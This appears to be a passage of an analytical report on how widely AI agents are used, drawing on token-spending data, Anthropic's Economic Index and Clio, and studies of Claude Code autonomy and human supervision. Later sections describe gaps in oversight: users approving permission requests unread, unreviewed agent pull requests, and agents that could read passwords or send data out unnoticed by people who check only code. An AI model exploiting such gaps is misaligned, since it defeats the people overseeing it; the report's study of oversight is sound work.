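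The rest of the fall comes from price cuts and cheaper models. OpenRouter's Peter Walker writes in OnlyCFO that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, account for about 60% of the service's weekly tokens but only 26% of its spending. A token on a closed model therefore costs more than four times as much on average. The gap is wider at Vercel, a cloud company that runs a similar gateway, where open-weight models had 56% of tokens and 14% of spending in August 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

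Ramp's data on American businesses show the same pattern, though the drop in prices was smaller. The average price they paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early September (Fortune, 2026). UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that spending had jumped 42% in July and that token use kept growing when spending growth slowed. From 23 September to 23 October, spending rose 8.9%.

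Ramp's Ara Kharazian attributes the slowdown in spending mainly to price competition between the large developers. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, he describes smaller open-weight developers as still marginal, although they account for 60% of tokens on OpenRouter. Ramp's and OpenRouter's customers evidently buy different things, but in both groups use kept rising while spending slowed. Flat spending is therefore weak evidence that agent use has stopped growing.

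Spending also doesn't reliably show how many companies use agents, because a few firms spend far more than the rest. According to UA.News, the median company on Ramp pays $12 to $15 per employee a month for AI, while the top 1% spent nearly $10,000 per employee over the summer.

### Tokens, computing power and useful work

A large model uses far more computation per token than a small one. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* compares what models charge for one million new prompt tokens and 200,000 output tokens, using list prices from November 2026. That much text costs $0.20 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and $16 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Prices include profit margins, so the eightyfold difference isn't an exact ratio of computing power, but the two models clearly don't need the same hardware for the same number of tokens.

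Hardware time also depends on the type of token. A model can process many new prompt tokens at once, but it writes its output one token at a time. A million output tokens therefore occupy the hardware for much longer than a million new prompt tokens, and a million cached tokens take the least time.

More tokens don't necessarily mean more useful work, because a badly designed agent uses more of them to reach the same result. PPC Land mentions an advertising system whose developers merged twelve tool calls into one agent to save tokens. If the 50-step agent replaced twelve of its steps with one that also added 1,000 tokens, it would finish the same job with almost a third fewer prompt tokens.

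Failed attempts also count toward the token total, which grows with every retry. Walker gives the example of a $1.00 request that fails one time in five, which brings the average cost of a success to $1.25. PPC Land cites a KPMG survey, published in August 2026, in which 49% of business leaders had scaled back agents because running them cost more than the results were worth.

Cost per task avoids some of these problems because it holds the work constant. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs each model on the same set of tasks and adds up the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task and its predecessor, Fable 5, $3.14, even though the newer model charged 75% less for storing text in the cache. Longer reasoning and answers added more to the cost than the cheaper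 caching saved. Because the tasks are fixed, cost per task doesn't show how much work people give to agents.

Ramp has used cached tokens as a proxy for agentic use, and found that their share of Google's tokens was less than half their share of its competitors' tokens. The proxy reflects the repetition typical of an agent loop, but it also rises when a provider improves its caching. On OpenRouter, the median provider's cached share of agents' tokens nearly doubled in eight months, so a trend in the proxy over that period would be misleading. Comparing companies at one time is safer. In January, Google and Anthropic both cached between 65% and 80% of agents' prompt tokens on OpenRouter, which suggests that Google's low share on Ramp comes mostly from how customers use its models.

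The number of tool calls would be a better measure of the shift to agents, because it doesn't change when a provider caches more or when an agent's instructions get longer. OpenRouter already records whether each request ended in a tool call, so it could publish that number for agentic, mixed and human keys, along with each group's spending and number of accounts.

OpenRouter could not record whether a person approved each call. A programmer using Claude Code gives or withholds permission on her own computer, and OpenRouter receives only the next request. A long pause before that request might mean that she was reading the proposed edit or that a slow test was still running.

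## The Anthropic Economic Index: how much people delegate to Claude

Since February 2025, Anthropic has analysed conversations with Claude for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that estimate how often people hand a task over and how often they work on it together with the model. OpenRouter counts tokens without reading the text, so its figures can't show what people asked for or how much of the work they did themselves. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, people handed over a larger share of tasks in August 2025 than in January, but the share had fallen somewhat by November. Businesses that use Claude through the API have handed over most of their tasks since the first count. In the spring of 2026, people left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in chat, even when they wanted the same kind of result.

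### How Clio sorts conversations

Users send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than employees could read, and many concern private matters. Anthropic therefore has Claude do the reading, through a system called Clio. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it works like this:

1. Clio draws a random sample of conversations.
2. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, for instance what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software adds facts it can count, such as the number of turns.
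3. Another model converts each written answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the answers whose numbers lie close together. A large sample can yield thousands of groups.
4. Clio discards every group that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Claude reads some of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
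6. Claude checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with WildChat, a public collection of chats. One user wanted a caption for a video on why small local businesses should use video marketing. Claude summarised the request in a sentence, and Clio grouped it with other requests for social media captions. That group is part of a larger one for social media content, which is part of one for digital marketing. An analyst can browse the groups' titles and see how many conversations each contains, but cannot open a user's chat.

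When a question has a fixed set of answers, Clio skips the grouping and counts how often Claude chose each answer, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The Index's delegation figures are counts of this sort.

To test the privacy steps, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude look for private information at several stages of a run over 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of Claude's summaries and none of the final group descriptions could identify a person or a specific small group. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of published results. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper by other outside researchers, describes a way to extract private information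 from such results.

When Anthropic investigates abuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a few authorised employees can trace results to accounts and read conversations that its systems have flagged.

### What the accuracy tests cover

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known subjects. Clio matched 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. Employees also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In a separate check of the groups, an average of 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there, though the mismatch was often subtle.

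All these figures concern the subject of a conversation. Anthropic warns in its appendix against citing them as evidence for Claude's judgements about behaviour, which the original tests did not cover. Whether a user delegated a task is a question of behaviour, so the 94% is little help in judging the Index's figures on delegation.

Claude also can't always tell from a conversation how much a user delegated. If someone pastes in a paragraph, types "fix this", receives a new version and leaves, Claude would probably record that they handed the task over. But they may have rewritten the paragraph themselves in another window, using two of Claude's phrases, and the log wouldn't show it. The appendix also cautions that when a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude gives one even where there is little evidence.

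The main error employees found in the summaries was that Claude left out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span more than one topic. The share is probably higher in long agent sessions, where one task leads to the next.

The sampling method can also affect the measured share of delegation. In some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly, so each was equally likely to be selected. In others, they sampled Claude's replies and kept one copy of each conversation, which made a conversation with 20 replies about ten times as likely to be included as one with two. If people delegate more or less in long conversations than in short ones, the two methods give different shares for the same week.

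Clio reports only patterns that many conversations share, so it can't pick out rare behaviour. It can help establish how common delegated work is, but its results would leave out a single harmful act by an agent because of the minimum group size.

### Automation and augmentation

The Index sorts conversations into five types of interaction, grouped as either automation or augmentation. In automation, Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user beyond the request. Automation covers "directive" conversations, such as a request to translate a document, and "feedback loops", in which the user asks for a correction, such as a more casual version of an edited email.

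In augmentation, the user stays involved in the thinking, for example by asking Claude to explain a concept, working through several versions of a plan with it, or asking for comments on her writing. The line between augmentation and automation is sometimes unclear. A user who asks for three changes to an email could be classified as in a feedback loop, which counts as automation, or as iterating on the task, which counts as augmentation, depending on how much she seems to contribute.

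The Index's automation and augmentation categories measure delegation, which overlaps with agent use but can change independently of it. Translating a document counts as automation, even though it needs no tools or agent loop. A programmer who argues over every design choice with Claude Code is using an agent, but her session could well count as augmentation.

### The rise and partial reversal on Claude.ai

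For its first report, in February 2025, Anthropic analysed over four million Claude.ai conversations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the version published as a paper, classifies 57% of use as augmentation and 43% as automation. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) summed this up as people using AI more as a collaborator than as an autonomous helper.

Anthropic's January 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026) gave slightly different numbers for that starting point, 56% and 41%. These add up to 97%, so the later calculation probably leaves about 3% of conversations outside both groups, while the original one divided them between the two. The table uses the later version throughout. The August split is the November figures minus the changes Anthropic reported.

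| Month of sample | Published | Augmentation | Automation | of which directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | February 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | September 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | January 2026 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Automation overtook augmentation in August and fell behind again by November. The directive share rose by 12 points while automation as a whole rose by 8, then fell by 7 while automation fell by 4. Feedback loops, the rest of automation, went from about 14% of conversations to 10% and back to about 13%. Part of the autumn drop in directive use was a shift to feedback loops, in which people still handed the task over but came back to ask for corrections.

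Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation, though slower than the August figure suggested. That is a reasonable guess, but three readings are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the net change over ten months is four points.

All of Anthropic's earlier reports, including that of March 2026, used seven-day samples, according to its June 2026 report, the first to sample conversations continuously. A single week can be unusual. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, as on an average day in May. August may also have been unusual, since many students are on holiday. But the autumn rise in augmentation came mainly from people iterating on tasks, and less from people asking Claude to explain things, so returning students with coursework questions probably account for little of it.

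Anthropic suggested that new features on Claude.ai had encouraged people to work with the model more closely. Between August and November it had added file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise how Claude does a particular kind of work. Anthropic didn't test this explanation, and file creation could just as easily have encouraged people to delegate more.

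Another possibility is that users moved some delegation from Claude.ai to Claude Code. Suppose 490 of every 1,000 Claude.ai conversations were automated in August, and users had moved 73 of those tasks, about one in seven, to Claude Code by November. Claude.ai would then have had 417 automated conversations out of 927, or 45%, which would account for the whole fall in automation without anyone delegating less. Computing tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, which is consistent with some migration. But migration is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the return to augmentation was spread across many occupations, and in 2025 Anthropic had no agent for office workers comparable to Claude Code.

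The average automation share can also change when the mix of users changes, even if existing users carry on as before. Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their sessions in May and June 2026 and found that women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, after accounting for occupation. It had earlier found that people in lower-income countries tend to use Claude in more automated ways, even for similar tasks.

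### Automation through the API

The September 2025 report was the first to cover the API. Anthropic found that 77% of business uses there were automated, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. In November, API use was still mostly automated, despite the autumn reversal on Claude.ai.

The share is high partly because programs send the API requests, often with no person present to discuss the answer. A company that has Claude extract the total from each incoming invoice is automating a task, but each request may be a single question and answer, with no loop. The 77% could therefore be far above agents' share of these records, and it is an upper estimate of that share only if nearly all agents count as automated.

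Between August and November 2025, office and administrative tasks rose from about 10% of API records to 13%, which Anthropic attributes to businesses automating work such as managing email, processing documents and scheduling. Computing tasks rose from 44% to 46%. Together, the ten most common tasks rose from 28% of records to 32%, and correcting software errors made up one record in ten.

Claude.ai and API use combined was probably mostly automated, even when Claude.ai use alone wasn't. In August, 49% of Claude.ai use and 77% of API use was automated, so automation would have passed half of the total if the API made up more than about 4% of all conversations and records. In November, that threshold would have been about 16%, if the API's automation rate was still 77%. Anthropic publishes shares but not volumes, so the actual mix is unknown. The total also combines different units, because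 one agent's job on the API may appear as many separate records.

### The same task in different products

Anthropic's June 2026 report takes a different approach because Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had made long tasks a growing part of use. It pools Cowork with chat, treats Claude Code separately and gives no new overall split between automation and augmentation in its main text. It puts more weight on the output people get, such as an explanation, a report or a piece of code, and on how much Claude decided for itself in producing it.

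Claude rated this autonomy on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Scores were lowest for translations and calculations, where the text or numbers largely determine the answer, and highest for websites, games and presentations, where the request leaves many choices open. Anthropic used a different scale, from 1 to 10, to rate individual tool calls, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

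Claude Code sessions scored higher than chat and Cowork conversations for 26 of 31 types of output. The average difference was 0.37 points, and for scripts and snippets of code it was 0.53. A difference of 0.37 is modest on a scale whose ends are four points apart. It is equivalent to 37 of every 100 sessions moving up one point and the rest staying the same.

Anthropic estimates that about a third of the gap, or roughly 0.12 points, arises because people ask Claude Code for things that leave more to the model, such as whole apps. The remaining two thirds, about 0.25 points, come from people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code.

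The contrast is clearest for blog posts and articles, because the requests are similar across the products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one of these took 13 rounds of exchange between the user and Claude, while the median Claude Code session took one human prompt. A chat user might ask for an outline, reject two of its points, paste in a paragraph she wrote and then go through the draft section by section. In Claude Code, she might point the agent to a folder of notes and earlier posts and ask for a finished draft.

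Better models don't explain most of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable and expensive line of models, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a cheaper line, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The rest of the gap could come from the product, the people who choose it, or both. An agent that can open files needs fewer messages to learn what the user wants, which would reduce the number of rounds for anyone. But people who write blog posts in a programmer's tool are unusual, and they may already have been more willing to delegate. Anthropic could separate the two causes by following the same users as they moved from chat to Claude Code and comparing the same kind of task before and after.

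The gap between Claude Code and chat alone is probably larger than 0.37, because the chat figure also includes Cowork. Cowork has much the same abilities as Claude Code, so people may delegate to it in a similar way.

In chat and Cowork, the types of output that used more tokens also tended to be those in which people left more to the model, with a correlation of 0.68 between token use and autonomy. Tokens are still a poor measure of how many choices an agent faces.

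However, users didn't do less when Claude did more. Anthropic matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic sees this as closer to people working with the model than to the model replacing them. The finding covers chat and Cowork, where users are present by design, and may not hold in Claude Code.

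Also, a user who sends a single prompt may still be watching, since they can approve edits with a keystroke instead of a new message. How long Claude Code works between interruptions and how often users approve its actions automatically are separate measurements.

### Agents for office work

Until 2026 most evidence on agents concerned programmers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 for some subscribers with Mac computers, after people had begun to use Claude Code for nontechnical tasks. Some of them had never opened a terminal, the text window in which Claude Code first ran, but were using Claude Code to organise folders and write spreadsheet formulas.

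Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorted 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May into 20 kinds of work. Business processes and operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets or combining scattered updates into one report, made up 33.4%. Content creation and copywriting made up 16.4%. Software development came third with 8.7%, followed by technical infrastructure with 7%, research with 6.4% and data analysis with 5.8%. About 84% of Cowork sessions were for something other than software development or technical infrastructure.

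The largest category, business processes, is so large partly because the scheme has no separate labels for marketing, finance or human resources, and much of that work is counted there. Software has its own label, so its share isn't affected.

The sampled sessions came from more than 600,000 organisations, so at least that many used Cowork in those three weeks. This is one of the few public figures that help show how many users have adopted an agent, rather than how many tokens agents use. Anthropic doesn't give the size of these organisations, and some may consist of one person. The figure also doesn't show whether they used Cowork instead of chat or in addition to it.

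The rest of the data can't show growth. Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, so a tenfold rise in use could leave the sample the same size, and the sample underweights busy hours. The category shares also shifted around 11 May, apparently because Anthropic had changed how it labelled sessions, and it chose its three weeks to begin after the shift. In July Anthropic extended Cowork to the web and mobile phones (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Later figures will include people who start a task from a phone, so a change in the mix of work could reflect the new devices as much as a change in habits.

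### Results from outside researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published the first results from a trial in which three outside teams designed their own studies using Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The teams received only the counts and group descriptions, and Anthropic could not block findings it disliked. One team, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University, studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May.

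The Stanford researchers found that people delegated a consequential task, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. People did this most often when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. But in nearly three quarters of conversations, the user set the direction while Claude assisted, and users usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it.

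These results are compatible with an automation share of 45% or more, because the Stanford question is about who chose the goal and the Index is about who did the work to reach it. A woman who tells Claude to draft a letter disputing a bill, and then edits the draft, has set the direction. The Index might still count her conversation as directive, because she gave one instruction and Claude did the writing. High stakes don't indicate an agent either, since a person can get legal advice from a plain chat and carry out every step herself.

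The trial also showed that results depend heavily on how a question is worded. The outside groups could test their questions on WildChat, where they could read the underlying chats, but they could not read Claude's conversations. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the University of Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased instruction had distorted them.

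## Claude Code and the Claude API: how long agents run and who supervises them

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long agents work before they stop. It also measured how closely people supervise Claude after handing over a task, which the Economic Index does not show. Most stretches of work in Claude Code lasted under a minute, but the longest nearly doubled in length in about three months. Experienced users were more likely to let Claude Code act without asking permission, and they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic took this to mean that they had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it worked. Later data suggest that many users had not been reading the permission requests carefully.

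### Whole sessions and single actions

The study draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, where the researchers had whole sessions and could see whether the user had turned off permission requests and when the user interrupted. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software.

Thousands of customers have built a much wider range of agents on the API, but the researchers had only isolated tool calls from it (998,481 in total). Claude read each call together with the standing instructions and earlier messages in the same request, then judged how risky the action was, how independently the agent was acting, and whether a person seemed to be involved.

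Suppose a shop's agent emails a customer about a refund. Claude can see that a person was involved if the request includes an employee's message telling the agent to go ahead. But if the employee approves the email by clicking a button in the shop's own software, the request may contain no sign of the approval.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. It stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell after mid-January, apparently to about 42 minutes.

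Clock time is an imperfect measure of autonomy because the same work can take different amounts of time. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 writes output 2.5 times as fast as the standard version, so 50 minutes of writing would take 20 minutes for the same work. An agent can also shorten a turn by splitting a job among several subagents that work at the same time. Idle time can make a run longer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that woke every ten minutes to check something and produced no output. Jellyfish sells software that measures the productivity of engineering teams, and it studied Claude Code through its customers' usage logs.

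Growth in the number of users can make it hard to tell from turn lengths whether people are working differently. Suppose users run a million turns a week and 1,000 of these last more than 45 minutes, so that the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. Newcomers then double the number of turns but never let Claude work for more than ten minutes. Now only one turn in 2,000 exceeds 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile falls even though existing users work as before. Anthropic's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suggests this as one possible cause of the observed decline, along with people's return from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. An influx of newcomers could also have kept the median near 45 seconds while experienced users' turns grew longer.

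The autumn rise was smooth, which is roughly what one would expect even if better models were the main cause, because the chart is a seven-day average and people take time to switch to a new model and discover what it can do. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole reason, because they should have produced a jump at each release. The outside evidence is mixed. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, points out that turn lengths rebounded with the release of Opus 4.6. In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile for the next model, Opus 4.7, went above 150 minutes during its first weeks and then settled near 90, within Opus 4.6's range of 70 to 100. The early spike may have come from people who try new models immediately.

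Two outside sources give a rough check on Anthropic's figures. *SWE-chat* (2026) studies a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which analyses the same data, reports 5,851 sessions, 82.9% of them from Claude Code.

| Source | Period | Median turn | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
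| Anthropic | Late September 2025 | about 45 seconds | – | under 25 minutes |
| Anthropic | Early January 2026 | about 45 seconds | – | over 45 minutes |
| *SWE-chat* | Published April 2026 | – | – | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

In all three sources, turns are usually short and occasionally very long. The *SWE-chat* figure probably rests on only a few dozen turns, since it covers a thousandth of the turns in about 5,000 sessions. Jellyfish's figure is higher partly because its customers are companies with professional engineers, whereas Anthropic's data also include hobbyists who tried Claude Code over the holidays. Jellyfish's logs also don't record whether a person or a script launched a session, so some of its longest turns may have run with nobody present. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, so its median of one minute is the lowest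 value its method can give.

Claude Code is less closely supervised than a median turn of under a minute suggests, because the longest turns take up a large part of its running time. Jellyfish's 95th percentile is 8 minutes. My guesses at average turn lengths that fit Jellyfish's percentiles are 1 minute for the shorter half of turns, 3 minutes for the next 45%, 12 for the next 4%, 45 for the next 0.9% and 150 for the longest 0.1%. With these averages, the mean turn would last 2.9 minutes, and the longest 5% of turns would account for more than a third of Claude Code's running time.

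### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

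A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per user prompt on average. It took about eight per prompt in sessions where the user kept control of execution and about 16 in sessions where Claude did most of the planning. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and about one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

These shares count every decision equally. Choosing a file name and choosing to restart a company's server are both execution decisions, and Claude's 80% share doesn't show how many were like the restart. Such decisions may have become more common. Sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it and monitoring live systems, rose from 14% to 21% of the total over the seven months, while sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit by restoring the previous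 version of the file, but a bad deployment may reach customers before she notices.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

At the time of the February study, Claude Code still asked for permission by default, but users could turn the requests off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic describes this as trust building steadily, though it adds that some users may have been adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves.

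There is also a selection effect. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Showing that experience changes habits would require comparing the same people's early and late sessions.

Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that new users approve each action and can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

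The interruption rate per turn is misleading, though, if experienced users' turns contain more actions. In Anthropic's later study, each prompt set off about five actions in sessions by novices and about 12 in sessions by experts. If new users resemble the novices and experienced users resemble the experts, new users' 5% rate comes to one interruption per 100 actions and experienced users' 9% rate to one per 133, so experienced users interrupt slightly less often per action. This comparison is rough because the later study rated how well people knew the task, not how long they had used Claude Code. Still, the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't establish that experienced users watch more closely.

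People also interrupt Claude for reasons unrelated to oversight. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, they stepped in because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, they wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt about 3% of turns to correct Claude or give it information.

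Claude can also stop by itself to ask a question. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and Anthropic found that it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% were to request missing passwords or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

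Anthropic's claim that Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it may not hold outside Anthropic's own data. *SWE-chat* found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while Claude asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2%. The developers in that collection chose to record their sessions, and they may write clearer requests than most users or work on simpler tasks. The two studies may also have counted questions differently.

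Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. This decline is compatible with interruptions rising with experience, because the internal figure compares dates and counts interventions per session, and the other compares users and counts interrupted turns. Employees were also using better models by December, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded, and the users studied were people who build the product.

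### Monitoring or inattention

Experienced users may have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, but Anthropic's later figures suggest that many of the approvals they gave up had little value. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high rate is reasonable, but Anthropic believes that many people click without reading. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

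An experiment supports Anthropic's suspicion. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people stop reading as requests pile up. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they were probably less careful than a programmer with access to her company's database. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would refuse such a command in ordinary work, but the low stakes don't explain why refusals fell during the session.

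Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these numbers. The article justifies making auto mode the default, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic earns more when agents run longer, and it says auto mode lets them. Its February recommendation that governments not require human approval of every action also serves this commercial interest.

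Academic evidence, however, is consistent with Anthropic's. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often, as did developers who knew of security or privacy incidents. The second finding suggests that ignorance of the dangers isn't the main reason, though heavy users may simply be more likely to hear about incidents. The sample isn't representative. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing rushed, duplicate and automated ones.

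Users seem to supervise agents most carefully when reviewing plans and results. *SWE-chat* finds that users pushed back on Claude's response after roughly 46% of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of about 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise describes developers who begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, then check what it produces.

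Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, examined pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review before someone merges them) on public GitHub projects in July and August 2026. In the larger projects, 54.5% of the 268 merged pull requests from agents had no human reviewer. Because the sample is small, the true share could be about six points higher or lower. The person who merged a change may also have read it without leaving a formal review.

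Anthropic's reading is partly right. Experienced users who turn off permission requests often lose little oversight, because they weren't reading the requests, and many of them do check plans and finished code. But an agent that reads a file of passwords or sends data to an outside server may leave no trace in the code. A person who checks only the code would miss it, and she could interrupt the agent only if she was watching at that moment.

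The February figures on auto-approve are also out of date. They count full auto-approve, but by June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets Claude run some shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system) without asking. Many of these rules allow almost any command, yet the users who wrote them would probably still count as approving manually. Permission checks were off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

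Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a trial in March. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in this mode unless the user had chosen another default, and in late October Anthropic said it would extend this to most of its other apps. If auto mode's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A count of how many people let Claude act without asking would now mostly reflect Anthropic's choice of default, so it can't be compared with the earlier 20% and 40%.

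### Agents on the API

Anthropic found that 73% of the 998,481 tool calls from the API appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

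Anthropic treats its figures on human involvement as upper bounds. When its researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A request may contain text written by someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a website comment the agent is screening. So at least 27% of the calls, about 270,000 in the sample, appeared to have nobody involved. Neither Claude nor the researchers could see any review done in the customer's own software, and counting such review would lower that number.

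Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence. The first explanation is more worrying because it implies that people will supervise a smaller share of individual actions as agents take on longer jobs, regardless of who is using them.

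Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls from the text of the request, which may not show whether a file that the agent deletes has a backup. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be higher, because a long job involves many calls.

The figures have other limitations. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes many of the riskiest calls, including apparent data thefts, came from security tests. Software engineering probably makes up a smaller share of agents than of calls, because the sample favors agents that work in many small steps. Its share of calls was also measured in late 2025 and early 2026, when Cowork was still new to office workers. Even in Claude Code, writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% of sessions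 in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026.

Anthropic also averaged Claude's autonomy scores, which run from 1 to 10, over groups of similar calls. Groups at 3 or 4 included restaurant reservations and small changes to code. Routine health checks on computer systems (8.0) and watching an inbox for urgent business messages (7.5) were among the highest. Agents do both jobs in the background, typically when nobody has asked them anything.

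### Background and scheduled runs

Anthropic's study of 400,000 interactive sessions excludes "headless" runs, in which someone gives Claude Code a single command and gets back the result with no conversation. It also excludes programs that run Claude Code's agent loop through a software development kit. Anthropic says these uses make up "a substantial share of activity" but gives no number.

Automated use of Claude was at least large enough to disrupt Anthropic's pricing. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reports that subscribers' automated use had shared its limits with chat, and that heavy use by outside tools was hard to sustain under a flat monthly fee. Anthropic announced that from 15 June it would move automated use to a separate monthly credit, charged at full API prices.

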